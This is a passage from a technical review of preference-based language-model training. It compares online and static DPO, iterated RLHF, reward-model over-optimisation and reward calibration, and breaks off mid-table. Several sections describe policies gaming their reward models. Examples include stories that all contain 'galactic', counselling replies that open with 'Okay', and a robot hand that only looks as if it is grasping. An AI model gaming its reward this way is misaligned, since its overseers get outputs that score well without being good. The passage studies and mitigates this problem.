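Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because of coverage, since a changing policy writes more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. They saved every pair of responses from an online run, together with the proxy's choices, and trained a new policy on the saved data. In the original order, this reproduces the online run apart from numerical noise in the hardware, because the same starting model is trained on the same batches. Losing one or two batches was enough to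 make the learning curves diverge. When they shuffled the pairs, keeping the same prompts, responses and choices, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original static data, except on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did not reduce performance, but heavier shuffling did. The timing of the pairs therefore matters as well as their content, and a pair seems to teach the policy most when it resembles what the policy would currently write.

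Tang and colleagues tested whether static training did badly because the stored responses were poor. They sampled new pairs from the finished online policies, which had very high win rates, and labelled them with the gold model. A static policy trained on this much better data was barely better than the SFT model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy better than the one that generated the data, assuming the data can contain every possible response. In practice, a well-trained policy generates a narrow range of responses, far from what the SFT model would produce.

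Two more datasets help separate the effect of response quality from the effect of closeness to the model's own responses. In one, each pair had a response from the SFT model and a response from the online policy after 800 training steps. In the other, the responses came from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. Both datasets paired a weaker model with a stronger one, but training on the pairs that included an SFT response produced the better static policy. The original dataset was also hard to improve on. The SFT model had trained on the responses in that dataset, so they were already close to its own.

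Their third hypothesis concerned classification. IPO trains a policy to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, but the separate proxy preference model did this better, ranking roughly 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while static policies peaked at about 70%. Among static policies, however, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote the best responses but ranked the stored pairs no better than chance. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the way an online policy's responses change during training. As soon as the policy makes progress on one batch, it starts writing different responses, so it never becomes good at classifying any fixed set.

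This matters for reward calibration because a developer might use an online-trained policy's implicit reward to predict people's preferences. If that reward ranks stored pairs at chance level, any confident preference probability it gives for them is miscalibrated, however good the policy's own responses are. The policies also ranked pairs of their own samples no better than chance.

The remaining two hypotheses were that the gap came from the loss or from the size of the model. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the winning response in each pair, and the online advantage persisted except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on shuffled online data matched online training quite well, so coverage explains more of the gap when the loss doesn't also make losing responses less likely. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between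 static and online training only slowly. On two of three tasks, it narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data much more, so part of the damage from shuffling may be specific to small models.

These models are very small by current standards, a model judged the responses, and the evaluation prompts came from the training data. The experiment is still unusually informative because the shuffling test changes only when the policy trains on each response, while keeping the responses and their labels fixed.

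### How the same labels can teach more

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) stated the puzzle as a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start from the data processing inequality, which implies that processing a dataset can't add information about the preferences behind it. Fitting a reward model to the labels can lose information but can't add any, and sampling from the policy can't add any either.

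Suppose that every reward function the reward model can represent has the form $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some available policy, and that every available policy gives such a reward function. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that best fits the labels directly. The best-fitting reward function is then $\log \hat\pi$. Now train a policy on that reward, with β = 1 and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The optimum is

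$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

so the detour through a reward model ends exactly where direct fitting would have ended. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence between DPO and RLHF with a reference model, provided the available policies include the optimum. Neither result depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

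They then tried to reproduce this equality with Pythia models on TL;DR. Both arms used DPO with the same hyperparameters. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same labels, and differed only by one extra linear layer. For the online arm, they sampled 25 responses per prompt from the SFT model and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge and the same number of gradient steps in each arm, the online policy won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used the whole dataset or a fraction of it. Training a finished DPO policy for a round on its own responses also helped more than a second pass over the stored pairs.

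Their tests gave little support to several explanations. Weaker regularisation in static training can't be the full explanation, because both arms used the same regulariser. If extra samples simply made the optimisation easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it barely changed the win rate.

Their preferred explanation is that judging is easier to learn than writing. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token in turn, and the value of a token depends on everything that could follow it. Under the entropy-regularised objective, the value of adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is

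$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \,\text{beginning with}\, s,a} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

DPO has to learn these values directly from the comparisons, while a reward model only has to learn $r$. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a set of labels can be large enough to train a good reward model but too small to train a good policy with DPO. Online training then uses computation, instead of more labels, to find a policy that the reward model scores highly.

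Some of the evidence fits this account well. Reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the implicit rewards of policies of the same size. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several responses about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear benefit. A fairly simple reward model therefore seems to be enough for judging summaries.

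The account also predicts that the online advantage disappears when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, and online training added about one percentage point at most. In another test, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Predicting that score well requires the reference, which also makes writing a high-scoring summary trivial. Online training gave no improvement, although an extra pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

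A theory based on coverage would also predict the small gap for two-word responses, because there are far fewer of them than full summaries and a stored dataset covers them much better. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the judge theory. When Swamy and colleagues built the static dataset entirely from the SFT model's own samples, with GPT-4o's labels, static DPO did about as well as a round of online DPO from the SFT model. If the separate judge were what mattered, it should arguably have helped here too. Online DPO regained its advantage when they sampled from the DPO policy instead, which suggests that having responses from the current policy itself matters.

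### How much of the gain comes from the judge

A developer could also use the judge and skip the fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a static method of this kind called DP3O. It fits a separate reward model to the stored pairs, then uses the model's predictions to soften the labels. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the labelled winner, the policy trains with the DPO loss towards

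$$\tilde p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With α = 0, the recorded label affects the policy only through the reward model, which estimates how divided people would be from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. If the reward model predicts a 70% chance that people prefer the recorded winner, the gap in implicit reward settles at 0.85 for α = 0, the same gap as if labellers had split seven to three, and at 1.73 for α = 0.5.

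Zhang and colleagues compared DP3O with iterative DPO on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic HH, using a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. A larger gold reward model provided the preferences and judged the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds with a frozen reward model, using a third of the prompts in each round and choosing the best and worst of eight responses. Each win rate below is the mean of two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

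| Method | Responses | Source of the training signal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | Original labels | 63.3% |
| DP3O | Stored | Labels softened by a separate reward model | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh | The policy's implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh | A separate reward model, hard labels | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | Fresh | A separate reward model, soft labels | 74.3% |

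Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time (1.55 hours against 2.67), but it recovers only about half of the gap between static and iterative DPO. Fresh responses gained 3.5 points over static DPO without a separate reward model, and adding one gained another 5.9, so much of the improvement in this experiment came from the reward model.

The loop also started slowly, with win rates of 41.2% after one round and 61.8% after two, both below static DPO's. Each round used a third of the prompts, so the early checkpoints had seen less data. Still, a developer who stopped after two rounds would have spent compute on generating responses and ended up with a worse model.

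These experiments also bear on reward calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained DPO's implicit reward and a separate reward model on randomly assigned labels, which have no pattern to learn. After three epochs, the DPO policy had memorised nearly all of the labels, while the separate model still predicted them at chance level. A reward that memorises labels this easily will tend to be overconfident about people's preferences. On ordinary data, the separate model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than DPO's.

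That last comparison may exaggerate the difference. The paper's formula for the implicit probabilities omits β, which was 0.05 in training. If the measured probabilities follow this formula, every implicit reward gap is 20 times too large, and rescaling by a single temperature could remove much of the apparent miscalibration. But the separate model was also better at picking the best and worst of several fresh responses, a difference that rescaling wouldn't remove.

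A separate reward model isn't necessarily well calibrated either. In another test, where a language model supplied the true preferences, the separate reward model ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly but had an ECE of 0.24. A smaller language model prompted to act as the judge did much worse, with 52.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.46.

Iterative training can do worse than static training when the reward model is inaccurate. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels at random, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than static DPO (54.4% versus 49.1%), though DP3O's was higher still at 59.6%. With 45% flipped, static DPO's win rate was 37.6%, while iterative DPO's was 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third. Iterative DPO turns each of the reward model's weak preferences into a hard label, and it selects the pair of responses with the largest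 predicted difference, which can easily be the pair with the largest error. It then trains on that pair and samples new responses from the updated model.

### Coverage that improves with the policy

A third explanation for the online advantage is that coverage improves over several rounds. In most coverage theory, coverage is a fixed property of the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* follows how it changes as the policy learns. The first batch of responses comes from the SFT model and covers the best policy's responses poorly. If the batch is large enough, training on it still moves the policy closer to the best one. The next batch then covers the best policy's responses better, so the same number of comparisons gives a better estimate.

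The resulting difference in sample size can be large. Let $C$ be the worst-case coverage constant, ε the error one is willing to accept in the policy's parameters, and $R$ a bound on how far those parameters may have to move from the SFT model's. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is of order

$$\text{static: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{online: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

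With $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 3 and ε = 0.1, static training needs about a million comparisons and online training about 34,000. Poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons that static training needs to reach a given precision. It also raises the number needed in each round of online training, but online training needs few rounds.

The proof doesn't resolve the puzzle of the shared labels, because it assumes that every round brings new labels that follow people's true preferences. It also covers only a simple class of policies. If a frozen reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges on the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. The theorem therefore supports collecting new human labels each round more strongly than reusing old ones.

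The experiments in the same paper do use a frozen reward model, and they test freshness more cleanly than the theory does. On TL;DR, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote a first batch of pairs and a reward model labelled them. The static arm made five passes over this batch. The online arm wrote a new batch before each of its five rounds, and the same reward model labelled every batch. The static policy levelled off early and got worse after the first pass, while the online policy kept improving. Both arms had a separate judge and began with the SFT model's own responses, so neither can explain the difference.

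A larger test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts and AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for response length. The starting model scored 32.0%, and off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3% after three epochs. Online DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. As in the DP3O experiments, the online run overtook off-policy DPO only in later rounds. Without the length adjustment, its final lead was 2.4 points instead of 4.2.

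The shuffling experiment also counts against any explanation that relies on the judge alone, because the shuffled data contained all of the proxy preference model's choices and a static policy still couldn't make good use of them. Most plausibly, a separate judge extracts more from the labels, and the policy benefits most when the judge chooses between responses the policy might write now. The relative size of the two effects probably varies with the task, the loss and the size of the model.

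### When other models' responses are better

All the comparisons so far favour the model's own responses, but they rely heavily on summarisation tasks and small models. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) varied the source of the responses for two 8-billion-parameter Llama-based models and separated the results by task type. One dataset contained UltraFeedback's stored responses, some of them from stronger models. The other contained the SFT model's own responses to the same prompts, from which a large reward model chose the best and worst.

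Averaged over all tasks, the source of the responses made little difference. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.9% with stored responses and 27.3% with the model's own. On individual tasks, the model's own responses were better by 5.7 points for maths and 7.0 for coding, but worse by 2.9 for creative writing and 3.3 for personal recommendations.

The pattern makes sense if judging is easier than writing only for some tasks. A reward model can often identify a correct solution that the policy would have difficulty producing, whereas a good poem may be about as hard to identify as to write. But the evidence for this division is weak, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts. Each category is therefore fairly small, and a three-point difference within one could easily be chance.

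Li and Khashabi also sampled the model's own responses only once, before training. They tested whether a model should learn from its own first attempts or from other models' responses, which isn't quite a test of repeated sampling and training. In the Llama experiment in *Coverage Improvement*, the online advantage appeared in the second and third rounds, which Li and Khashabi's design doesn't have.

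Their best results came from drawing half of the pairs from stored responses and half from the model's own, while keeping the total number the same. The win rate rose to 29.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the second model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, it was 20.6%, compared with 14.2% using only stored responses and 15.2% using only the model's own. The mixture also beat HyPO, Song and colleagues' hybrid method.

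Variety alone doesn't explain why stored responses helped. Li and Khashabi tried to make the model's own responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature or prompting for different answers. Both methods made the trained model worse because the added variety came largely from poor responses. When they filtered the stored data, choosing the highest-quality pairs generally worked better than choosing those the model was most likely to write or those with the greatest contrast.

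This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that a static learner gained almost nothing from excellent responses written by a well-trained policy. Both results could hold if high quality helps only when enough of the data stays close to what the model already writes. Both responses in every pair came from a distant policy in the DeepMind experiment, while half of the data in the mixture came from the model itself. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

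### Choosing where the responses come from

Developers of leading models had largely settled on online training by early 2025. Swamy and colleagues observed that the most capable models were almost always trained online against a learned reward model, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also trained on their own responses. The developers' choice is weak evidence about what suits a small laboratory, since large ones can generate far more responses and often have much better reward models.

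A developer with a fixed set of human labels should first fit a separate reward model and test it on held-out comparisons. If the reward model does little better than chance, using it in an online training loop is likely to make the policy worse, and the budget should go on better labels. If the reward model is good but generating responses costs too much, using its probabilities as soft labels on the stored pairs should capture part of the gain from online training.

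If the budget allows, the policy should write new responses before each round, because repeated passes over the first batch bring diminishing or negative returns. A developer should plan for at least three rounds before comparing the result with static training. Good stored responses are worth keeping in the mixture, especially for open-ended tasks and when stronger models wrote them. Iterative training is hardest to justify when responses are very short, or when judging a response is as hard as writing it.

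## Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model each round

A policy trained against a fixed reward model eventually writes responses unlike any that people compared to train that model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters, and concludes that the reward model became less reliable at high scores, where there were few comparisons. Training pushes a policy towards those scores, so the paper proposes iterated RLHF to collect the missing comparisons.

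### Evidence that the reward model fails at high scores

To measure reward calibration, Bai and colleagues held out 35% of their comparisons, grouped the pairs by the gap in reward, and checked how often the crowdworker had preferred the higher-scoring response. For the reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers preferred that response about as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

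This result covers responses from before any reinforcement learning. It groups pairs only by the gap between their two scores, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones fall into the same group if their gaps match. The plot therefore can't show whether calibration worsens at high scores, although the paper cites it as evidence that it does.

Another test kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. The higher the threshold, the less often the reward model ranked a pair correctly. This drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model was poorly calibrated, because two excellent responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should then predict close to 50%. Bai and colleagues list similar scores as one explanation for the drop, along with the difficulty of telling good responses apart and the small number of them in the data.

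Bai and colleagues found clearer evidence in a split-half experiment. They trained one reward model on each half of the comparisons, then trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores for the policy's responses agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other one. Larger reward models were more robust. Both models learned from the same crowdworkers' comparisons of the same kinds of response, so they probably share some errors that this test would miss.

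### The weekly loop

Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and picked the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the earlier comparisons, then trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which could leave crowdworkers with little to compare, so the researchers deployed several checkpoints from different rounds at once.

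The loop added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to an earlier 96,000. Of the earlier comparisons, 44,000 were between the starting model's responses and 52,000 came from rejection sampling, in which an early reward model picked the best of several attempts, usually 16. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs from the starting model, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the online policies. Good responses remained harder to rank, even after the reward model had trained on such responses.

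Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policy to one trained on the earlier data alone. The online policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. One 52-billion-parameter policy learned from a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The other learned from a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three sources. All other settings matched. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data.

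So newer comparisons can be more useful than the same number of old ones, though it is less clear why. Two thirds of the comparisons in the mixture were between responses from better models than the starting one, but only one third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. The gain could therefore reflect the quality of the responses as much as how new they were. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better at the job during the project.

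Even at the end of the loop, the reward model considerably overestimated the improvement in the policy trained on it. A reward gap of one corresponds to 174 points on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess, so Bai and colleagues could compare the predicted improvement with the improvement implied by crowdworkers' choices. Part of the difference arose because the reward model scored single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers judged conversations that the tested models had helped to write from the start.

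Reward gaps may also fail to add up. Suppose people prefer B to A 88% of the time, and C to B 88% of the time. Each preference implies a gap of two, so the gap between A and C should be four, and people should prefer C to A 98% of the time. The real figure may well be lower. The rest of the discrepancy is the reward model's overconfidence about the policy's responses. The loop was originally meant to improve the reward model's calibration at high scores, but the controlled comparison measured which policy people preferred and did not test whether calibration had improved.

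### What the scaling law predicts for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for over-optimisation to a loop of this kind. For one round, it gives a true reward of $d(a - b\log d)$, with $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence. The constant $a$ sets the initial gain, and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Now divide the same distance into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of $d/k$, and the total is

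$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$ (a divergence of 100 nats), the true reward is about 3.1 for one round, 5.2 for two, 6.4 for three and 7.3 for four. With a single round, the true reward peaks at a distance of 10.3, so training longer against the first reward model would gain almost nothing. Four rounds more than double the reward at the same distance, although each extra round adds less than the one before.

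The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as good a guide around the current policy as the first was around the starting model. This assumption could fail in either direction. Bai and colleagues found that better responses are harder to rank, which would make later reward models worse, but a dataset that grows every round should make them better.

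The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds, so four steps of 2.5 total 10. This describes a loop in which each policy continues from the previous one and keeps moving in a similar direction. It doesn't describe the method of Bai and colleagues, who trained a new policy from the starting model each round.

The formula can't hold for many rounds. At $k = 100$ it predicts a reward of 16.9, which is more than the 10 that the policy would gain with no over-optimisation ($b = 0$). The curve is infinitely steep at a distance of zero, so the formula overstates the gain from many short rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down below some minimum distance per round, but they didn't measure that minimum.

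Some errors would survive any number of rounds. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise. A policy trained to score highly is then partly selecting for lucky noise. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the share of the apparent improvement that is real equals

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

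If the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, the policy gets three quarters of the improvement that the reward model predicts. This shortfall is part of $a$ in the formula, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. A new reward model with the same amount of noise has the same shortfall. More labels can reduce the noise, but that benefit comes from the labels, not from dividing training into rounds.

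Repeated labelling also won't correct mistakes that the labellers keep making. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If crowdworkers reward confident answers that they haven't checked, each round trains the reward model further to score confidence highly. Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect this problem, because they treat its scores as the truth.

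### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating this kind of training. The gold model labelled the pairs, a new reward model trained on them, and 6,000 steps of PPO produced the next policy. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could move far enough to over-optimise. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

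They varied three parts of the loop. The table gives the results in the fourth round.

| Part of the loop | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds | Highest true reward, with the clearest lead at 50–200 nats |
| Comparisons | Sample from all rounds, keeping the total fixed | Much better than round one, but below pooling |
| Comparisons | Use the latest round only | Slightly below the fixed-size sample |
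| Reward | Use the latest reward model | As good as combining models, at the smaller size |
| Reward | Average the scores of all reward models so far | No clear gain at 70M, close to pooling at 160M |
| Reward | Take the lowest score from any of them | Much better at 160M than at 70M, and close to pooling |
| Reward | Average their weights into one model | Similar to using the latest model |
| Policy's starting point | SFT model | Most robust |
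| Policy's starting point | A mixture of the last round's initial and final weights | Steady improvement on average, but badly over-optimised runs did not recover |
| Policy's starting point | The last round's policy | Over-optimised again in round two and did not recover |

Pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the SFT model did best with the small reward models. But by the fourth round, a pooled reward model had trained on four times as much data as one that used only the latest comparisons, so the difference between their results doesn't separate the benefits of fresh responses and more labels.

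The fixed-size options separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. In these runs, the fourth-round reward model had no more data than the first, yet it guided training much better. With the first reward model, the true reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, while with either fixed-size option it stayed positive. A likely reason is that the new comparisons included responses that had exploited the previous reward model, so the next one could learn that they were bad. Pooling brought a further gain beyond that from fresh data.

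These experiments may exaggerate how much collecting new labels and retraining each round helps a developer who starts with plenty of labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of all sizes barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 in the first round. The threshold may be different for their models and data, but their first reward model was probably poor, so it had a lot of room to improve. Bai and colleagues had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons before they trained any policy. Gao and colleagues also found that training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

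Over-optimised policies were hard to recover. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, using a fixed-size sample of comparisons, the average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. When they sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the SFT model, it improved every round, so the difference must lie in the policy. After long optimisation, the policy's responses had lost most of their variety, which left few alternatives for a better reward model to reinforce.

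This result matters for Gao and colleagues' formula, which adds distances across rounds and so assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. In practice, continuing from the previous policy was the least reliable choice. Restarting discards the previous round's policy training but keeps its labels. The mixed starting point became more competitive with larger reward models, and later rounds could in principle benefit from keeping some earlier progress. The KL penalty can be measured from a different model than the one training starts from.

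Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods. A small gap between the proxy's scores and the gold model's remained after four rounds with every option Wolf and colleagues tried. There is no theoretical guarantee that more rounds would close it. The loop has settled when retraining the reward model on the responses it leads to produces the same reward model. Known proofs that repeated retraining reaches this point assume that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Policy optimisation can violate this assumption, because a slight change in the scores may make a very different response the highest-scoring one.

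Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide problems among the highest-scoring responses. In every round the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence, most rapidly in the first round. They rescaled both sets of scores to have the same average and spread, which removes the reward scale that calibration depends on. The experiment is good evidence that repeated rounds reduce over-optimisation, but weaker evidence about reward calibration.

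### Updating the reward without new human labels

To avoid the cost of new human comparisons, several groups in 2026 looked for other ways to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the reward model on the policy's responses without an outside judge. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average reward the current policy will earn on a prompt. Responses that score above this average count as good examples, and those below it as bad ones. Early in training, SAVE ignores responses close to the average, where misclassification is most likely. The update raises the scores of the good examples and lowers those of the bad ones.

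SAVE raised a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, while further training on a static preference dataset raised it to 76.4%. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy, so that it kept generating the same kinds of response, the average was 76.5%. This suggests that a changing policy supplies more useful examples. But about two thirds of the 0.8-point difference comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench, so the result may not be very robust.

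The new reward model produced better policies. A fresh policy trained against it had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original. Wang and colleagues used policies of 3 to 4 billion parameters and had a language model judge the results.

SAVE will probably do less for calibration than for ranking. It trains the reward model to widen gaps between responses it has already ranked, without checking whether people agree. If the model wrongly prefers long answers, they will tend to score above average, and the update will raise their scores further. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simpler method that paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. It forced the reward model to separate responses even when both were correct, and average accuracy hardly changed. They measured only how often the reward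 model ranked pairs correctly, so SAVE's effect on the model's preference probabilities is unknown.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and correct its output. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads a sample of 32 responses and their scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list. If $n$ penalties apply, the policy's reward is

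$$r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it. It updates its list of penalties in the background, so training doesn't have to stop between rounds.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. In counselling, the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and a separate benchmark, MindEval, measured quality. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, even as the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Creative writing showed the same pattern on its own benchmark, where the score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 with the reward model alone and from 62.1 to 60.5 with Dynalize. Dynalize peaked higher on both tasks, so stopping at the best checkpoint would have recovered only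 part of the difference between the two methods.

The habits were often harmless in a single response. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A labeller comparing two such stories might have no reason to object to the word in either.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. From responses the policy had written during training, they built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against it, the MindEval score rose and then fell as before, mostly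 because the policy had learned different behaviors that exploited the reward model.

This result is a reason for caution about retraining only once and about using test-set accuracy to decide whether a reward model is safe to optimise. It is weaker evidence about iterated RLHF with human labellers, because the new pairs contained no new human judgements and the method chose the preferred responses partly by the old reward model's scores. Human labellers might have penalised problems that neither the old reward model nor the penalty writer detected. A second or third round might also have helped, as it did for Wolf and colleagues.

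### A judge that stayed calibrated

All of these methods assume that the reward needs updating as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested how long a frozen judge remains calibrated. Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer. It reads a maths problem and an answer, and gives a probability that the answer is correct. They asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The adjustment is like temperature scaling with an extra offset:

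$$r = \sigma\big(s \cdot \text{logit}(p) + c\big)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's averaged probability, $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $s$ and $c$ are the two fitted numbers. Agnihotri and Kapoor froze $s$ and $c$ and used $r$ as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Because the problems had known answers, they could compare every reward with the truth throughout training.

On 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge had an ECE of 0.074. A judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141 after the same adjustment. The first judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge's errors. The policy's accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards from the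 answer key (76.9%).

The results were worse on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. On average, the judge gave answers to these problems a 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the problem was that its probabilities were too high overall. About 36% of the answers used for the adjustment had been correct, so the offset suited easier problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend refitting the two numbers on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

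The same thing could happen in an iterative loop even if the problems don't change. As the policy improves, the share of correct answers changes, so an offset fitted to the first policy may no longer suit the fifth. A hundred training steps are too few to tell whether this happens. The probabilities here also concern correctness, which has a definite answer, and calibration may be harder to maintain for human preferences.

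### Checking calibration in each round

A developer who runs iterated RLHF already collects the labels needed to check the reward model, but needs to do the check before training on them. Once people have compared the current policy's responses, the developer should take the reward model that trained this policy, calculate the preference probability it gives for each pair, and compare these predictions with people's choices, bin by bin.

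The bins should depend on how high the scores are as well as on the gap between them. Suppose the developer sorts the pairs into three equal bins by average score. In the lower two, the reward model predicts that people will agree with it 80% of the time, and they do. In the top bin, it predicts 85%, but they agree 65% of the time. The model is therefore overconfident by 20 points about the responses that the next policy is most likely to imitate, yet the average error over all pairs is less than 7 points, which might look acceptable.

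A small sample is enough to find large calibration errors. With 100 pairs in a bin and agreement near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Four hundred pairs would halve it. A developer who splits 300 labels evenly across three bins can therefore detect a 20-point error in one of them, but not a 5-point error.

Some of the pairs should compare a response from the current policy with one from the SFT model. If both responses in a pair share a habit that the reward model overrates, the habit raises both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. Once nearly every story from the current policy contained the word "galactic", it would have been very hard to tell from comparisons among those stories that the reward model overrated the word. A story from the SFT model usually wouldn't contain it, so people's choices between the two could reveal the error. These pairs also test predictions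 of how much the trained policy has improved on the one it started from, which is what went wrong for Bai and colleagues.

After the check, the developer can add most of the labels to the pool for retraining, but should hold some out to test the new reward model. If the old model ranked responses in the top bin well but was too confident, fitting a temperature on these labels may be enough for now. If it ranked them little better than chance, rescaling will not help. The developer then needs more comparisons of high-scoring responses, and should restart the next policy from the SFT model in case the current one has already learned to exploit the old reward model's errors.

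## Choosing who labels each round: people, another model or the model itself

Few developers can afford thousands of new human comparisons every round, so many published loops use an AI judge instead. Any judge's random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but a constant bias matters more in a loop because it pushes the policy the same way every round.

| Who labels | Outside information added each round | Error that recurs |
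|---|---|---|
| People | New judgements of the current responses | Mistakes labellers share, such as trusting confident claims they haven't checked |
| A program with an answer key | Whether the final answer matches | Passing correct answers with bad reasoning |
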